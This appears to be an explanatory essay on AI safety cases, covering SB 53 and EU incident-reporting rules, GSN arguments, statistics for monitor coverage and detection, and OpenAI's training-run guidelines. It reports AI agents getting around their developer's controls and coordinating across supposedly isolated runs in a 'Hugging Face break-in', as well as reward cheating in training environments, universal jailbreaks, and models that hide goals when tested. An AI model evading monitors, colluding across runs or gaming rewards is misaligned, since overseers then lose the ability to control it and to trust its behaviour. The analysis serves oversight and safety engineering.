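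In an SB 53 framework, a developer has to explain, among other things, how it assesses whether its safeguards work, responds to critical safety incidents, and manages the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it has to describe the redactions and keep the full version for five years. The developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows the framework. A company could therefore break the law by knowingly publishing an inflated coverage figure, though leaving the figure out would not break it.

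The AI Act itself requires developers to test systemic-risk models, including with adversarial tests, and to reduce systemic risks. They must also document serious incidents and possible corrections. Under the code, the first incident report is due within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

### Reportable incidents

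SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

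By this definition, Anthropic probably didn't have to report its four cybersecurity incidents or the false police tip. None is known to have injured anyone, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the cybersecurity cases. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify because OpenAI's agents got around OpenAI's controls, but lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived the company and whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

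The EU code's category for cybersecurity breaches suits such incidents better, but the Act generally doesn't apply to a model that a company uses only for internal purposes that aren't essential to its products. Both of the main 2026 disclosures concerned models under test, some of which had not been released.

Reporting deadlines also start when someone discovers the incident. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and a 15-day deadline would not have shortened that delay. Singer and colleagues write that California still has to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

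### No required safety case or independent monitor test

SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach and summarize its assessments, but it does not require a safety case, a runtime monitor, a minimum detection rate or a measurement of coverage. A developer whose monitor detected 10% of harmful actions could comply if it followed its framework and described the monitor honestly.

The law also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because the state can penalise them for breaking their own commitments. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its main safety policy and contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. His argument has some merit, since a company that had committed itself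 in detail to one kind of monitor might be slow to replace it, but outside reviewers can hold a company only to the commitments it has made.

The EU code comes closer to a safety case, although it does not prescribe how to structure the argument. Its model reports must give detailed reasons for accepting the systemic risk, with safety margins, and state the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The full report goes to the AI Office, while the public gets at most a summary.

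SB 53 requires a developer to disclose how far it involved outside evaluators, but doesn't require it to involve any. Lawmakers removed a requirement for annual independent audits before they passed the bill. The EU code asks signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a suitable evaluator. These evaluators test the model and don't have to test the monitors on the company's internal agents. A company could therefore meet the code's requirement without letting an outsider check Apollo's first claim, that the company's monitors cover all its internal deployments.

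## Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is an operator's explanation of why its evidence, taken together, shows that the risk is acceptable. An operator that has a coverage audit, a held-out test, a red-teaming result and a month of alarm counts still has to give this explanation.

Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, military aircraft, cars and high-rise buildings. Feakins and colleagues describe a process that starts with hazards (potential sources of harm) rather than test results. Engineers first try to eliminate each hazard. If they can't, they make the harm less likely or less severe, and a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Under the British principle of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the owner may stop reducing the risk only when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

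For chemical weapons, the hazard begins with a model's training data, because developers can't remove every dangerous fact from it. Training the model to refuse reduces the risk, and a runtime monitor reduces it further. The case for a monitor is therefore one part of a larger safety argument.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope specifies which system the case covers and how people use it, and the objectives set how safe the system must be.

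### Drawing the argument

Engineers often draw a safety case's argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly developed at the University of York in the 1990s. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

Suppose a company offers a public assistant that answers questions in text and can't operate other software. It handles 10 million exchanges a month. A cascade like Anthropic's withholds answers that would help someone make a chemical weapon, and sends an alarm to a reviewer who can close the account. (The company and its figures are invented.) Its GSN diagram would contain these elements:

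| Element | Shape | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | rectangle | "Public use of the assistant does not create an unacceptable risk of chemical-weapons misuse" |
| Context | rounded rectangle | text only, ordinary accounts, and the company's definition of "unacceptable" |
| Strategy | parallelogram | argue that the monitor stops most attempts and that staff stop people who keep trying |
| Justification | oval marked J | why this is a sensible way to divide up the problem |
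| Assumption | oval marked A | "The paid testers are as skilled as real attackers" |
| Solution | circle | a reference to the red-teaming report |

Arrows lead from the top goal through the strategy to smaller goals, or sub-claims, and from those to the solutions. A diamond under a goal marks an unfinished part of the argument.

A solution is a reference to data or results, so an argument must connect it to a goal. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests on evidence, with no argument connecting them. A safety case that cited "no jailbreak in 1,500 hours" would have the same gap if the company gave no reason to think that its testers attack as well as real attackers.

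### Five sub-claims for the assistant

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. The table lists the strongest defeater for each of the company's sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: the monitor checks at least 99.9% of exchanges | auditors pick 2,995 exchanges at random from server records and find them all in the monitor's log | the server records include every copy of the model that the public can reach | a partner's app uses a copy that appears in neither record |
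| Detection: the monitor stops at least 95% of plain requests for help with chemical weapons | with a threshold fixed in advance, it misses 6 of 300 independent held-out requests | the test requests resemble the ones users will send | a user splits a project into questions that each look harmless |
| False alarms: the monitor flags at most 0.05% of harmless exchanges | it raises 4,000 alarms in a month of live traffic | harmless traffic and its scores stay about the same | a model update raises the scores of harmless exchanges |
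| Attack: skilled people with ordinary accounts find at most one universal jailbreak per 500 hours | paid testers find none in 1,500 hours | the testers are as good as the attackers | an automated attack finds one within a day |
| Response: reviewers act on at least 95% of alarms within 30 minutes | they act in time on all 59 alarms that managers plant at random hours | reviewers treat planted alarms like real ones | alarms arrive faster than reviewers can read them |

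Each of these results narrowly supports its sub-claim at 95% confidence. In the detection test, for example, six misses put the lower limit on the detection rate at about 96%. The test would still support the sub-claim with at most eight misses.

Testing with more requests of the same kind would not resolve the defeater about split projects, because the monitor scores one exchange at a time. The company could add a monitor that reads an account's whole history. It could instead narrow the claim to single exchanges and list split projects as an open doubt, which would take less work but give less protection.

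The attack defeater has a precedent, since outside experts with automated tools found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's two-stage classifier that the bounty programme had missed. The company could hire such experts, or restrict the claim to attackers without those tools. If it restricts the claim, the top goal needs some other protection against the excluded attackers.

The response claim depends on keeping false alarms within budget. At the full budget of 0.05%, the monitor raises 5,000 false alarms a month, or about seven an hour. One reviewer who spends five minutes on each can handle twelve an hour. If a model update doubles the false positive rate, about 14 alarms arrive every hour and the backlog grows by nearly two an hour. After a day, a new alarm waits almost four hours. The 59 planted alarms wouldn't have revealed this delay, because managers planted them in a normal month.

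### Does the conclusion follow?

Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is stricter than GSN about each step of an argument. It requires that the sub-claims, if true, guarantee the claim above them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to part of a safety case about cyber misuse.

The assistant's safety case fails this test in two places, one of which concerns people who try repeatedly. If the monitor has a 95% chance of stopping each plain request, and the attempts are independent, someone who sends 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. The calculation is the same as for repeated false alarms.

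A user can send 20 requests in much less than the 30 minutes the reviewers have. Every sub-claim could be true even if determined users regularly got past the monitor, leaving the model's training to refuse as the only obstacle.

The company can close most of this gap by automatically locking an account after its second alarm until a reviewer has looked at it. The user then succeeds only if the monitor misses at least one request before raising two alarms, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. If false alarms were independent, an ordinary user who sends 20 messages a day would be locked out by mistake on about one day in 21,000. A chemistry student would be locked out far more often, because their questions all look suspicious for the same reason. A banned user can also open a new account, so the safety case still needs evidence about how hard that is.

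The other gap is faulty equipment, one of the kinds of failure in the incident reports. A log entry shows that an exchange reached the monitor, but the monitor may still have scored it incorrectly. The company could extend the coverage claim to include correct scoring, and test this by sending a known harmful request through the live system every few minutes. If the request raised no alarm, the service would stop or switch to a backup monitor.

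### How much the evidence weighs

Assurance 2.0 also requires evidence to distinguish a claim from its opposite. A simple measure is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence *E* would be if the claim *C* were true and if it were false:

$$\frac{\Pr(E\mid C)}{\Pr(E\mid \text{not }C)}$$

Suppose the assistant is either strong, with testers finding one universal jailbreak per 15,000 hours on average, or weak, with one per 500 hours. The probability of finding none in 100 hours is 99% if the assistant is strong and 82% if it is weak, a ratio of only 1.2. For 1,500 hours, the probabilities are 90% and 5%, a ratio of 18. Someone who initially considered the two possibilities equally likely would be 55% confident that the assistant is strong if the shorter test found no jailbreak, and 95% confident if the longer one found none.

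Confidence in a claim is different from any probability within the claim. Barrett and colleagues compare it to a forecaster who predicts a sunny day and whose past forecasts of sun have been right 95% of the time. A company can make a stronger claim with less confidence or a weaker one with more. The same 1,500 clean hours support the following claims:

| Claim about universal jailbreaks | Confidence |
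|---|---|
| at most one per 326 hours | 99% |
| at most one per 500 hours | 95% |
| at most one per 1,000 hours | 78% |

A case that gives only the claim or only the confidence is therefore hard to judge.

### Adding up the doubts

The top goal needs all five sub-claims. Barrett and colleagues tried two ways to combine confidence in the parts of an argument. If *pᵢ* is the confidence in part *i*, they are

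$$P_{\text{sum of doubts}}=1-\sum_i(1-p_i),\qquad P_{\text{product}}=\prod_i p_i$$

Adding the doubts about each sub-claim gives a worst case for the overall claim, however the sub-claims depend on one another. Multiplying the confidences assumes that the sub-claims are independent. With 95% confidence in each of five sub-claims, overall confidence is 75% by the first method and 77% by the second. Both figures are generous because they treat a statistical confidence level as the probability that a sub-claim is true.

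Barrett and colleagues needed 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts of their safety case fragment to reach 95% confidence overall. They expect such confidence to be very hard to achieve, especially for judgements about the future, and a complete safety case has many more parts.

The assistant's five sub-claims would each need about 99% confidence. Collecting enough samples for that is feasible. The company would need 4,603 audited exchanges instead of 2,995, 90 planted alarms instead of 59, and about 2,300 clean hours of red-teaming instead of 1,500. But more data from the same source reduces only the error due to chance. If there is a 10% chance that the testers are much weaker than real attackers, no amount of extra testing by them can raise confidence in the attack claim much above 90%.

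A second, different argument for the same claim can reduce doubt further. If two arguments are independent and each leaves 10% doubt, together they leave 1%. But if half of each argument's doubt comes from the same source, such as a grading model that both arguments rely on, at least 5% remains.

Experts often disagree about the probabilities used in such calculations. Barrett and colleagues used language models in place of experts in a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates and revise them after seeing one another's reasons. Others can repeat the procedure and read the reasoning, so it is better than one engineer's guess. But this doesn't make the estimates accurate, and the models may share the same mistakes. The researchers found it difficult to establish numerical confidence in the safety case but thought that trying to estimate it improved the case.

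### Handling defeaters and remaining doubt

Under Assurance 2.0, people look for defeaters and record what they did about each one. If they refute a defeater, they add their reasons to the case. If a defeater turns out to be right, the company has to change the system or the claim, as it did with the automatic lock. Any unresolved defeater remains as a residual doubt, and the company needs an explicit reason for accepting it.

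Such an entry for the assistant might read, "A user could split a weapons project across many conversations. We have not measured how often this works. The head of safety accepts the risk until March, when the account-level monitor is due." Others can then hold the head of safety, as the risk owner, to that date.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that people from outside the company join the search, with the explicit goal of finding flaws. They suggest ranking defeaters by how much they could lower confidence, whether they break the logic, how likely they are to be right, and how much work they take to resolve. The problem of repeated attempts would come first here because it breaks the logic and takes a few minutes to check. A test with automated attack tools might take weeks, but it should also come early because a successful attack is quite likely.

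### What to record

A reader can check the case only if its evidence refers to a definite system. The company should record at least the following:

| Item | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| Model | exact version, system prompt and settings |
| Monitor | probe weights and layer, classifier version and prompt, and how the system combines their scores |
| Data | sources, labels, related cases, exclusions, and which part served for training, calibration or testing |
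| Threshold | the rule, the date on which the company fixed it, and the resulting number |
| Tests | every run, including failed, interrupted and abandoned ones |
| Claim | the exact wording, including which of Gao's three levels the evidence supports |
| Decisions | open doubts, who accepted them, and until when |

Failed runs matter because a company can get a clean result by trying often enough. Suppose testers find a jailbreak every 200 hours on average. A 500-hour campaign then has an 8% chance of producing no jailbreaks. If the company runs five such campaigns, there is a 35% chance that at least one produces none. A reader who sees only that campaign would think the system is far more robust than it is. The company can avoid this by reporting all 2,500 hours and every jailbreak found.

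### What reopens the case

The retest triggers listed earlier tell an operator when to measure again. A diagram with version numbers adds which parts of the argument have lost their support:

| Event | Sub-claims to reopen |
|---|---|
| the company releases a new version of the model | detection, false alarms, attack |
| a partner launches an app that uses the assistant | coverage, and false alarms if its users ask different questions |
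| someone publishes a working jailbreak | attack |
| reviewers miss the deadline on a planted alarm | response |
| the assistant gains memory or access to other software | all five, and the top goal |

Reopening a sub-claim also reopens every goal above it. The company should decide in advance what happens to the service while those goals are open. It could return to the previous model, lower the threshold and accept more refusals, or take the assistant offline. Without such a rule, the assistant would probably keep running under the old safety case while staff worked on a new one.

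### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's guidelines *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, apply some of these ideas to its frontier reinforcement learning runs, not to public services such as the assistant above. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any such run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

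Around the same time, OpenAI paused training of its newest models after reports of unexpected behaviour by AI agents increased, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). The Chinese news report also says that OpenAI was already applying its training safety guidelines and expected to revise them.

A more detailed account, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, says the documentation should cover three technical subjects: alignment training, containment (keeping a model inside its test environment) and monitoring. For alignment training, OpenAI wants people and programs to review the training data, and agents to find and fix environments where a model could get high scores by cheating. The monitors must detect a high share of known kinds of misalignment, and OpenAI must keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity.

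The procedure for approving a run works as follows:

1. The training team prepares the safety argument.
2. Another employee writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk. The training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders review the argument. They include the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run.
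4. During training, monitors raise alerts. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically.
5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security weakness, OpenAI activates a plan to pause all the relevant runs.

In Assurance 2.0's terms, the dissent is a search for defeaters, and the plan to pause runs is a rule for reopening the case. Internal oversight bodies can read the argument, and auditors get enough access to verify it. OpenAI says that after a serious incident it should publish its findings and notify affected outsiders as soon as possible.

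Giving every leader a veto makes approval harder than a majority vote would. Suppose three leaders each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw. At least one will notice it 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a majority. The benefit shrinks if all three rely on the same incomplete document, which is why the dissent matters. The leaders also work for the same company and may feel the same pressure to continue.

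The automatic pause would not have stopped the OpenAI tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because staff responded to the June alert and advised that the run could continue. An automatic pause prevents an alarm from going unread, but it does not correct a mistaken decision by someone who has read it. That requires another safeguard, such as OpenAI's rule that staff pause activity unless they can establish that the alarm is false.

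McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argues that an organisation controls an AI system only if someone there can notice serious trouble, contest a decision, halt the system and undo what happened, and would personally lose out by failing to act. OpenAI's guidelines provide for most of this, including a dissent to contest a decision and a veto to halt the system. Leaders have something to lose because their performance reviews take the safety argument into account. Undoing the damage requires tracing every later use of a misaligned model, such as grading another model or writing its training data, and OpenAI wants to be able to do this. McKee also wants companies to name the person responsible, give dates and numbers, and show that someone has already used or tested the means of stopping the system.

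OpenAI has since published more about stopping and containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own test environments before it resumed frontier training. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, also covers internal use and public services. The company can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). McKee wants figures of this kind, but this one excludes any time that passes before someone gives the instruction.

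An operator of a public assistant could adopt the dissent and the vetoes unchanged. Automatic pauses are harder to transfer from training runs, because pausing a popular assistant interrupts millions of people instead of delaying one company's work. If an alarm about misuse by a single user goes unanswered, locking that user's account would be a more proportionate default.

### The objection from established practice

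Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" but little of the method. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests of what happens when a bird hits the propeller are only one part of the argument for its safety. No other safety-critical industry would accept a developer's conclusion that a model is safe to release because tests of the finished model found no serious problem. If AI developers adopt none of the older techniques, the record of safety cases in those industries is no reason to use safety cases for AI.

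One could object that the older techniques solve a different problem. An aircraft is complicated, but engineers understand its parts, whereas developers can't fully explain how a language model works. Unlike aircraft parts, language models also face attackers who constantly try to make them fail. Feakins and colleagues accept part of this objection and expect many quantitative methods, including formal proofs, to work poorly on such systems.

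However, this reply is no excuse for developers to skip the rest of the method. A company can keep a log of hazards, name a risk owner and record its design decisions without understanding a model's internals. In the example, staff could have found the partner's unmonitored app before launch if they had updated a hazard log whenever the company signed a contract. OpenAI's guidelines are also a step toward what Feakins and colleagues want, since they apply during training as well as at release.

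Feakins and colleagues sketch their own GSN case, whose top goal is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers two hazards, deceptive alignment and help with weapons of mass destruction, and gives controls for use during development, during deployment and after deployment. The evidence comes from published research, not from tests of a particular system. The sketch is therefore a useful template, but it doesn't show whether a developer could gather enough evidence to complete it.

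### Where the system ends

A different objection concerns the concepts that a safety case takes for granted. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) explains that engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. They overlook risks they are responsible for if the boundary is too narrow, and have to address risks they can't control if it is too wide. They also specify the conditions in which the system will operate, called the operational design domain, and usually focus on intended use rather than attacks. Long argues that applying these methods to advanced AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems studied in agent foundations, the theory of what an agent is and how it behaves.

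In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents used their message board to share discoveries between runs that were supposed to be independent, which shows how hard it is to draw a boundary around an agent. Autio (2026), in *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, asks whether the agent in this incident was the model's weights, one running copy, or the whole group of communicating copies. The answer affects whether a developer would retrain the model, restart a copy or close the message board. A safety case that treated each run as a separate system would have missed the cooperation.

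The operational design domain is just as awkward to apply to a capable agent, because the agent can change its own surroundings, as these agents did when they reached the internet. By contrast, an engineer can specify the weather in which a self-driving car may operate, and the car can't change the weather.

The objection is fairly weak for the text-only assistant, because the company can draw the boundary around the model, the monitor, the surrounding software and the reviewers, all of which it controls. Attackers belong to the environment, and the attack claim explicitly covers them even though they don't use the assistant as intended. The boundary is much less certain if the assistant has memory, can operate other software or can exchange messages with other agents.

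A company can still treat the boundary as a claim and test it. It could list every channel through which one run might affect another and have testers look for more. OpenAI's red-teaming agents found ways to communicate across supposedly isolated tasks in its October exercise. Such a search can correct a boundary that was too narrow but can't establish that the new one is wide enough, so the strength of this reply depends on how capable the agent is.

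### When a case becomes advocacy

People who write a safety case try to show that a system is safe, which may make them worse at noticing that it isn't. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who expects "bad epistemic effects" on researchers for this reason. He also doubts that safety cases would have much influence on less responsible companies.

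Safety engineers call a safety case "paper safety" when it only confirms what its writers already believed. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades. The safety case had become a paperwork exercise and missed the danger.

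Commercial pressure makes the problem worse. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises proposals that would make a company halt development if outside auditors found its safety case unconvincing. Westover argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pushed for permission to continue. The likely outcome is "safetywashing", in which dangerous development goes on with the auditors' approval.

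Westover also objects that a safety case covers the danger of deploying a model but not the danger that someone steals it or the methods behind it. The rule could discourage companies from running tests in which a model might misbehave. Westover wants a more mature science of risk assessment, but argues that companies and governments should slow AI development without waiting for it.

Defenders can point to the method's safeguards against one-sidedness, such as a written dissent, a search by outsiders for defeaters, and a complete record of failed runs. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is built from evidence about risk collected throughout development, not from arguments assembled at the end. The post that quotes Greenblatt also cites Lucas Texeira and colleagues, who think safety cases can help different groups of researchers work together.

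These safeguards work best for claims that a test could clearly refute. The assistant's detection claim fails if the monitor misses nine of the 300 test requests, and a hostile reviewer can count the misses. It is much less clear which result would refute the claim that a capable model has no hidden goals, since a model with such goals might behave well whenever it recognised a test. Westover's objection is strongest for claims like this one, because auditors would have to decide between competing judgements while the company waited to continue.
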